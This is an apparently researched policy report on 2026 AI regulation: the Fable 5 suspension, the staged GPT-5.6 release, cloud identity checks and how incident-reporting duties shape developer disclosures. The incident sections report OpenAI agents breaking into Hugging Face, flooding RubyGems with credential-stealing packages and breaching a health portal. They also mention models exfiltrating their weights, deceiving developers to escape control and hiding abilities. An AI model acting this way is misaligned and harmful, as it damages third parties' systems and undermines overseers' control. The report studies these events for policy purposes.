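While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices wanted the model to go first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 and released the model generally on July 9, so most customers waited about two weeks.

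TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration was to approve customers case by case, using criteria it hadn't made clear. Officials intended the delay, because they wanted to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. As a side effect, some companies got a better model before their competitors, who couldn't examine the reasons.

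Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official also said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies, citing the clause against mandatory licensing in the June 2 executive order. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. OpenAI's managers could hardly have ignored the possibility that the bureau would use those tools.

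OpenAI might have limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 even without the threat. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners because the model was good at hacking, and no government order required it to. But according to The Information, Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI was staging the release because of the government's request, and that agreeing was the fastest way to a wide release. OpenAI also said that it didn't want such previews to become the norm. The request therefore probably delayed the general release, although we can't tell how much of the two weeks OpenAI would have spent on a limited preview anyway.

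### Did users switch to other suppliers?

European companies had the most reason to reconsider relying on American models, because the US government had shown it could cut off their access to one overnight. Reuters interviewed several of these companies at a conference in Paris that June, and Zawya carried the article. The telecoms company Orange said the restrictions had made it "patently clear" that Europe needs AI it can control. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the data company ChapsVision said they use a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider.

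They were already doing this before the order, so the order can at most have encouraged them to go further. None of them gave figures for how much work they had moved, and Renault said it wasn't yet using the Chinese model DeepSeek in a meaningful way. Adding a second American supplier would protect them only against an order aimed at a single company. To be safe from American orders in general, they would need a model that runs on their own servers, and the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud complained that the only good ones left were Chinese.

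Many European firms still preferred American services. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says that most put productivity and competitive performance ahead of independence. The software company SAP wrote that same month that running everything locally may be "neither feasible nor desirable". Raconteur also points to cloud agreements that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google, but these date from May, before the order, so they aren't evidence of how firms responded to it.

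The best data on actual use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each supplier's share of the text that users sent through OpenRouter. The table combines the shares of OpenAI and Google and, separately, those of four Chinese companies.

| Supplier | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
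|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its peak. The table doesn't support this very well, because the five Chinese suppliers' combined share of traffic fell from 67.6% in the week of the order to 65.8% two weeks later. If anything, GLM-5.2 seems to have drawn its users mainly from other Chinese models, whose share fell by 8.5 points.

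Anthropic's share also fell less when measured from before the launch of Fable 5, which had raised it in the second week of June. By the end of the month, the share was only 1.5 points below its pre-launch level. Because total traffic on OpenRouter was growing, Anthropic was handling over a fifth more text there than in the first week of June. These comparisons may still understate the suspension's effect, because Fable 5 might have kept attracting users if the order had not been issued.

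GLM's rise from zero is also partly an artefact, because the weekly shares appear to leave out an older model, GLM-5.1. The same article's daily figures show GLM-5.1 receiving about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. Its traffic jumped to 345 billion tokens on June 17 and collapsed two days later. This fits the launch of GLM-5.2 much better than the order issued on June 12, since traffic to GLM-5.1 was below its usual level on the three days in between.

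Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so their effects are very hard to separate. A strong new model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted users anyway, though the suspension may have helped publicize it. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai promoted its model by referring to frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable", and that its shares rose more than 30% in a day.

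Chinese models already had two-thirds of the traffic on OpenRouter in the first week of June, before Fable 5 was released. They were also much cheaper. Gordon lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50, though the gap per task can be smaller because some cheap models use more tokens to reach an answer. A developer who chose a Chinese model in late June may simply have been saving money.

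OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they have chosen a service designed to let them change models in minutes, so they probably respond faster than a bank or a hospital would. Ramp, which handles spending for American businesses, has more ordinary customers. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that among Ramp's customers who buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, though most of that period came before the order.

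Anthropic kept gaining business customers, according to Ramp's data. In July, the first month after the suspension, its share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, while OpenAI's rose by about 0.2 points to 39.7%. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, which Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributes to its price. So the order removed a model that most business customers weren't going to use much. However, Ramp's data cover American firms, and foreign firms had more reason to leave.

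On this evidence, the order caused at most a small and perhaps temporary shift on one platform. European worries about depending on American suppliers could have larger effects over several years, as contracts come up for renewal, but the figures from June and July are too early to show them.

### A licence with no published requirements

The most common criticism of the order was about how the government made its decisions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary scheme of June 2 was a licensing regime. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. In July Ball joined OpenAI, which had an interest in the question, but he had published the criticism on June 26 and had made the same argument when President Trump signed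 the order.

Lutnick's statement when the controls ended supports Ball's description. He said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, the White House official denied that any approval existed. A developer reading both statements couldn't be sure whether it needed permission or how to get it.

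The government's best defence is that it had to move quickly. Writing a general rule can take months, and a flaw that helps attackers is most dangerous in the days after someone finds it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that when officials fear a jailbreak has given foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. If the officials are wrong, customers lose a few weeks of service, but if they are right and wait, someone may attack a hospital or a power grid before they act.

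This is a good reason for sending a letter on June 12 without consulting anyone, but a weaker one for leaving out the details of the concern, as Anthropic says the letter did, or for not telling other developers over the following weeks what would bring a similar order. Officials may have wanted to keep the jailbreak secret, but they could have left out the technique and still said how much risk they would accept. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control with technical parameters that apply to every developer. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

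Secrecy also made it hard to rule out favouritism. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes, and a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about the technology and not just about one company. Still, the order to Anthropic left it unable to serve anyone, while OpenAI received only a request and could serve its chosen partners from the start.

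Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported on July 29 that the government was close to a final version of the voluntary review process, but that it was still unclear which models it covered, how the review would work and whether companies could really decline. Semafor reported that the administration had said it wouldn't publish the text. As of December 2026, no official version appears to be public.

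Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on July 7 that Legion had withdrawn its claims, which mattered much less once its engineers could use Fable 5 again. No judge has therefore ruled on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and the department could rely on the same theory in another letter.

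## What do identity checks and usage monitoring do to users?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched two models off for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that wants to be ready for an order to cut off foreign users has to ask customers for their nationality in advance. Other rules would make cloud companies, which rent out computing power, find out who is training large models. The legal duty falls on the company, but its customers have to hand over their personal details, and some lose access because they can't prove who they are or look too risky to serve.

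### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers from American cloud companies to get an American internet address. According to The Record, this helps them hide because the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Biden's October 2023 AI order added reports on foreigners who train large models. The department put both into one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

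Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have needed details of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The provider would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers but not American ones.

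Providers could have chosen their own verification methods and would not have had to ask for a national identity number. They would have had to decide in advance when to refuse or close an account they couldn't verify, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could appeal. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

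The AI part of the proposal would have required a provider to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer was using its servers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would have reported the customer's details and the existence of the training run. The department planned to publish the technical criteria later, possibly including an amount of compute. A provider would have counted as knowing about a run if it was aware that one was highly probable or deliberately avoided finding out. That definition would have given providers a reason to watch how customers used their servers, although the proposal didn't tell them to inspect every job.

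The proposal never became binding. In March 2025, the AI law database AGORA listed *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted. The last step in the Digital Policy Alert tracker is the end of the comment period in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI reports but did not affect his own 2021 order on identity checks.

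### What the industry objected to

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies and similar businesses, argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without verifying everyone. This objection is strong because if a provider verifies only people who say they are foreign, a hacker in Moscow can claim to live in Ohio. The rule would therefore either miss the people it was meant to find or require Americans to prove their identity too.

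The coalition also thought the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to cover blogging platforms. The department was unsure how many companies the rule would affect and estimated between 25 and 1,837. It reached the upper figure by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country.

The two sides disagreed even more about cost. According to the coalition, the department estimated that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while a survey of global banks found that their reviews took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. But the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and banks probably examine a corporate client far more thoroughly than the proposal required for someone renting a server. The department's figure may be about right for a simple account but much too low for a company with several foreign owners.

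Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that skilled attackers would get around the checks by stealing the credentials of legitimate American users. He also warned that European customers might switch providers if they feared that American officials could see their data. Both groups cited a presidential advisory committee that concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers. The committee isn't very independent, since it consists of industry executives, but stolen identities are a real problem.

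### Checks on customers' customers

In November 2026, an interim rule from the Commerce Department made some checks on cloud customers unavoidable. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use them to rent more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other countries. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about a year to train a model with 10^25 operations.

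According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre can't or won't give a supplier enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) states that the rule also applies when someone uses the chips to train or supply models for the restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore advises that suppliers and data centres may need to know about their customers' customers. For example, a Malaysian start-up that rents a large cluster and sells a chatbot to businesses might have to tell the data centre who those businesses are.

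The rule also encourages data centres to monitor what their customers do. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. To rely on the exemption, a data centre must be confident that its customer isn't also using the chips to generate text or images.

WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority for all of this, given its earlier advice on remote use. The department had already started asking about remote users in January, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which concerned chip sales to China. The November rule took effect on November 19, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. It is too early to know how many of those customers will lose access, or how many others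 will leave to avoid answering questions.

### Who gets the restricted models

Developers make similar checks, mostly voluntarily, when a customer wants a model's most dangerous abilities. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models through its API. They need a government-issued identity document from a country OpenAI serves, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

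OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The programme lets people who verify their identity, and companies that apply on behalf of their teams, use its models for security work that its ordinary safeguards might block. Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations.

It is harder to give individuals fuller access to a model's biology capabilities, because checking their identity reveals little about whether they have a safe laboratory. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered a less restricted version to some life-science institutions. It considered their intended use and the quality of their biosafety and security, so a biologist working alone would struggle to qualify.

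| Check or limit | What the customer has to show | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal for cloud customers | Identity, contact and payment details, owners | Never in force |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Headquarters, parent company and, in some cases, its own customers | Legally required |
| OpenAI's verification of organisations | Government-issued identity document | Company policy |
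| OpenAI's cybersecurity programme | Verified identity, or an application from an employer | Company policy |
| OpenAI's life-science programme | Suitable institution, research purpose and safety controls | Company policy |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selection by Anthropic | Company policy, apart from the federal order of June 2026 |

The law can still influence these policies. The EU's code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce systemic risk but does not require it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to apply any such limits they promise in their published safety frameworks.

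These programmes favour people who work for well-known organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need help finding its flaws more than a bank does, but the bank can much more easily prove that it is trustworthy. Access can also depend on nationality and ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. Most of these limits are the developers' own precautions, not side effects of regulation.

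### False alarms in large computing jobs

To report a training run, a cloud company has to find it among its customers' other work. It can count the chips a customer rents, and measure their power use and the traffic between them, without reading the customer's data. But it can only infer from these measurements what the customer is doing.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 large computing jobs are reportable. An automatic screen catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

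Correct flags: 0.90 × 10 = 9

False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Share of flags that are wrong: 200 / 209 ≈ 96%

The screen is rarely wrong about a job, but nearly all the jobs are harmless, so false flags far outnumber correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the harmless jobs.

The company could instead run a second test on the flagged jobs. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about eight reportable jobs and four harmless ones would remain, but the two tests together would have missed two of the ten reportable jobs. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because a job that resembles AI training on one test will often resemble it on the other.

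Scientists would probably trigger many of the false alarms. Simulations of the climate or large molecules can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, as AI training does. A screen could use numerical precision to distinguish the two, since many simulations use 64-bit numbers while developers usually train language models with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. This method works less well now that scientists also train neural networks to forecast the weather or predict protein shapes.

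How much a false alarm harms a scientist depends on how the company responds. If the company lets the job run and asks a few questions, the scientist loses half an hour. If it stops the job, a research group could lose weeks of work or miss its slot on a shared machine. The group might also have to describe unpublished research to a company that sells competing services.

A high compute threshold avoids most of this. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in computing, which few scientific projects can afford. A run of 10^23, the Biden order's threshold for biological models, costs only about $70,000. Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens:

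6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is over twenty times the biological threshold. Officials wanted to know about powerful biological models, so flagging Evo 2 would serve the threshold's purpose, but it would also extend the reporting system to academic biologists.

### Banks that dropped risky customers

Laws against money laundering have required banks to verify customers and report suspicious transactions for decades. A bank can reduce its risk of a fine by examining each doubtful customer or by refusing to serve the whole group the customer belongs to. The second approach, called de-risking, is usually cheaper.

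*Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, surveyed about 400 American banks, including those along the Mexican border, about their decisions from 2014 to 2016. An estimated 80% of the border banks (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or not offered accounts for types of customers that drew closer attention from regulators, such as small businesses that handle a lot of cash. The report also compared counties across the country and found that those with a higher risk of money laundering were more likely to lose bank branches.

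The survey counts banks rather than customers, so a bank that turned away five shops counts as much as one that turned away five hundred. It also can't show how many of those customers were innocent, and the border has more money laundering than most places. But the banks themselves cited regulators' attention to a type of customer as a reason for turning customers away, which is good evidence that the rules contributed.

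Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, looked for a similar effect between countries using data from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. After an international body listed a country as high-risk, the number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10%. Some of the missing payments may have been criminal, in which case the listing worked as intended.

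The comparison with banking is weakest for large cloud customers. If a bank earns $300 a year from an account and a review costs $500, it saves money by closing the account, even if the customer is almost certainly honest. A cloud company that makes a 10% profit on a $7 million training run earns $700,000, so it can afford a $4,500 review. The comparison fits small customers better. A developer that earns $20 a month from a subscriber can't pay someone to investigate each failed identity check, and will be tempted to reject the subscriber automatically.

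Voci objects to the comparison because banks in most countries follow common standards for verifying customers, while foreign cloud companies generally don't check identities. A customer whom an American provider rejects can therefore go abroad. This makes exclusion less harmful, but it also makes the checks less useful for security, since criminals can go abroad too.

### Privacy against security

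The case for identity checks is much stronger when they apply only to the largest customers. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time, to capture high-risk frontier development while sparing other developers as far as possible. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the United States would try to get other countries to adopt similar checks. Egan and Heim argue that this would control the development and spread of frontier models more precisely and flexibly than restricting chip exports. A provider can cut off one dangerous customer and keep serving the rest, but a government can't take back a chip after it has been exported.

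Such a scheme would reduce privacy only slightly, because a provider normally knows a good deal about a company that spends $70 million with it. The industry's point about stolen identities is also much weaker here. A hacker who needs one cheap server for a weekend can use a stolen card, but a developer would find it hard to pay for months of training that way. A foreign government could set up a front company, so the provider would still have to find out who owns its customer.

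Verifying every cloud customer would add less security and expose far more people. Thieves have more chances to steal identity documents when more companies collect them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach involving an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had supplied in disputes over their age. Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident, for example, might rent a server to publish reports that a government wants to suppress.

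Even a high threshold might not keep small customers out of the reporting system for long. A developer could split its work among several providers so that none saw a reportable amount, though slow connections between sites would make training less efficient. To catch this, someone would have to combine the providers' records, including those of many customers whose computing is well below the threshold.

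## Do reporting duties change what developers write down and disclose?

AI developers decide what to disclose about their safety promises, accidents and training compute, much as cloud companies with reporting duties decide which training runs are suspicious enough to report. Legal penalties can influence what developers decide. A developer that can be penalized for breaking a promise has a reason to word its promises vaguely. It may also stop publishing anything the law doesn't require. It may report too few incidents if the legal definition is narrow, or too many if it fears a fine for failing to report one.

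### Safety frameworks before and after January 2026

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but it leaves them to decide most of what they promise. A vague promise is safer for a company than a specific one, even if it does the same testing. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to misuse each new model, and they spend only 150. The company has plainly broken its promise and could owe up to $1 million. If it had promised "appropriate" outside testing, a prosecutor would have to argue that 150 hours was not appropriate.

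Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Few large developers therefore had to start publishing because of the law, though it may keep some from withdrawing their frameworks.

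The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that those five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also finds the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

The leading developers didn't respond to SB 53 by writing less. It is harder to tell whether their promises became vaguer, because a longer document can contain fewer firm promises. A researcher could check by counting the promises specific enough to break in each company's last framework before the law and its first one after. But SB 53 would not be the only possible cause of a change, since the European duties began at around the same time and the models were becoming more capable.

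The clearest change is that some companies now keep one document for legal compliance and another for voluntary policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The website TensorFeed, which is not a well-established source, reports that OpenAI did much the same in May 2026.

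If a company publishes a voluntary document separate from the one the law requires, it can set ambitious goals there without risking a fine for missing them, so the public may learn more about its plans. But the company can change the voluntary document whenever it likes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then five between February and July 2026.

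A court might not accept the separation between a developer's voluntary policy and the framework SB 53 requires. The law defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, so a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the definition.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Sam Altman had said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach that level of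 risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said a model needs the safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in this model. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

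The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The disputed wording was probably not a response to SB 53, because OpenAI adopted that version of its framework in April 2025, about five months before the governor signed the law. But the ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence it wouldn't have had if the framework had stated that high cybersecurity risk was enough on its own. Lawyers at other companies may have noticed this, and may also have noticed that the argument embarrassed OpenAI and that an explicit autonomy condition would have avoided it. A cautious company could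 therefore make its promises narrower and clearer, which would make them easier to check but would protect the public in fewer cases.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but it must follow the plan and be honest about it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

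Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. The company pledged to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new version without that pledge. The timing suggests a legal motive, since few promises would be more expensive for a developer to be forced to keep than one to stop work.

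The other evidence mostly suggests that the law was not why Anthropic removed the pledge. Anthropic had already moved its legal compliance into a separate document in December, so removing the pledge from the voluntary policy reduced its legal risk only slightly. The pledge may still have carried some risk there, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

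The idea of revising the policy also came before SB 53's requirement to publish a framework, which legislators added in July 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year. European officials were already drafting their code of practice in early 2025, though, so Anthropic could have foreseen some kind of enforceable framework.

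The company's stated reasons have more to do with competition and feasibility. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger level, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

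These explanations come from the company itself, which would have little reason to say so if it feared prosecutors. But it did face competitive pressure, and the pledge would have become much harder to keep as models approached the next danger levels. Competition and feasibility explain the change better than SB 53 does.

Karnofsky's account also shows how a promise that is hard to keep can distort the assessment that triggers it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A pause required by law would create the same pressure, and probably more, if the developer did its own testing.

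People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. Even if SB 53 had applied to the pledge, Anthropic could have dropped it as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

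The revision also led Anthropic to publish more. The company now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund note that the contents seem broadly similar to what developers must send to California and what the EU's code expects. The laws may have made these reports easier to produce, since the company has to gather much of the information anyway. Anthropic went beyond the legal minimum in what it made public, but it had also endorsed SB 53.

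Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's voluntary February policy no longer covers radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, and doesn't explain why. But Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers all three, probably because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

### Incidents that escape the definition

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why this duty may cover less than it appears to. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident counts as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to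 health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI's agents probably caused none of these harms when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The closest is harm to property, but that seems to cover only physical property, and the agents damaged only computer systems and data. Read literally, the Act may not have required a report of the break-in.

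The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording, but neither document is binding. LawAI argues that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because their examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment.

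A second gap concerns models that aren't on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it publicly on July 9, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If only internal models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting it.

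OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it reported a third incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing RubyGems report. OpenAI may also have considered the incident too minor to count under any definition. Without the Act, the AI Office might not have received a report either, so the missing report is more a weakness of the rule than a side effect. It would be a side effect if the definition had led OpenAI to withhold information it would otherwise have volunteered, but no public evidence shows that.

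California's definition is narrower in some ways. According to LawAI, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer therefore might not have to tell the state that a foreign government had copied its frontier model. A model that deceives its developer to escape control counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer may not be able to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked in August 2026 for the law to go further.

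California requires developers to send it summaries of their assessments of internal risks. The duty covers only the assessments a developer has chosen to make, which creates an incentive to investigate less. No developer is known to have cut back its testing for this reason. If one did, both the company and the state would know less about its models.

Regulators also have little experience with these duties. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

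### When banks report too much

Some governments have complained that banks send them far too many reports of suspicious transactions. The economist Előd Takáts built a model of how this happens. In Takáts (2011), *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, banks send reports to a government agency, which uses them to decide what to investigate. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report money laundering but nothing if it reports an innocent customer. In a simplified version, the bank files a report when

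p × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction turns out to be criminal, F is the fine for not reporting it and c is the cost of filing.

Suppose a report costs $50 to file and a bank handles 10,000 transactions. The bank sees a 30% chance of crime in 100 of them and a 0.1% chance in each of the other 9,900. If the fine for each unreported crime is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.5% chance of being criminal, so it files 100 reports. An agency that can investigate 100 cases finds about 30 crimes.

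If the government raises the fine to $100,000, the bank reports anything above 0.05%, which means all 10,000 transactions. About 40 of them are criminal. If the agency can't tell which ones worried the bank most, it has to choose its 100 cases at random:

100 × (40 / 10,000) = 0.4

On average, the agency now finds less than one crime. The reports cover every criminal transaction, but the agency can no longer use them to decide which transactions to investigate. Real reports include details of the transaction, so an agency could sort them to some extent and the loss would be smaller.

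Takáts finds the American evidence consistent with his model. Fines rose up to the mid-2000s and banks filed many more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering fell. But investigators also moved to counter-terrorism work after September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions even if the reports were as useful as before.

Italian evidence is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential records to study how banks' reporting changed after officials inspected them. The inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can show a bank what it should have noticed, while the threat of a fine mainly encourages it to file more. Dutch regulators relied more on cooperation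 and less on sanctions, and reports there became fewer and better.

AI regulators are unlikely to receive too many reports to handle under current rules. Perhaps a dozen developers have to report, the definitions are narrow, and California's maximum fine is small for companies of their size. The risk would grow if legislators also required reports of near misses, as LawAI recommends, because a developer's monitoring software may flag thousands of suspicious actions by AI agents. But LawAI would mostly define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, which would give a nervous developer less reason to report everything.

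### Do developers publish training compute less often?

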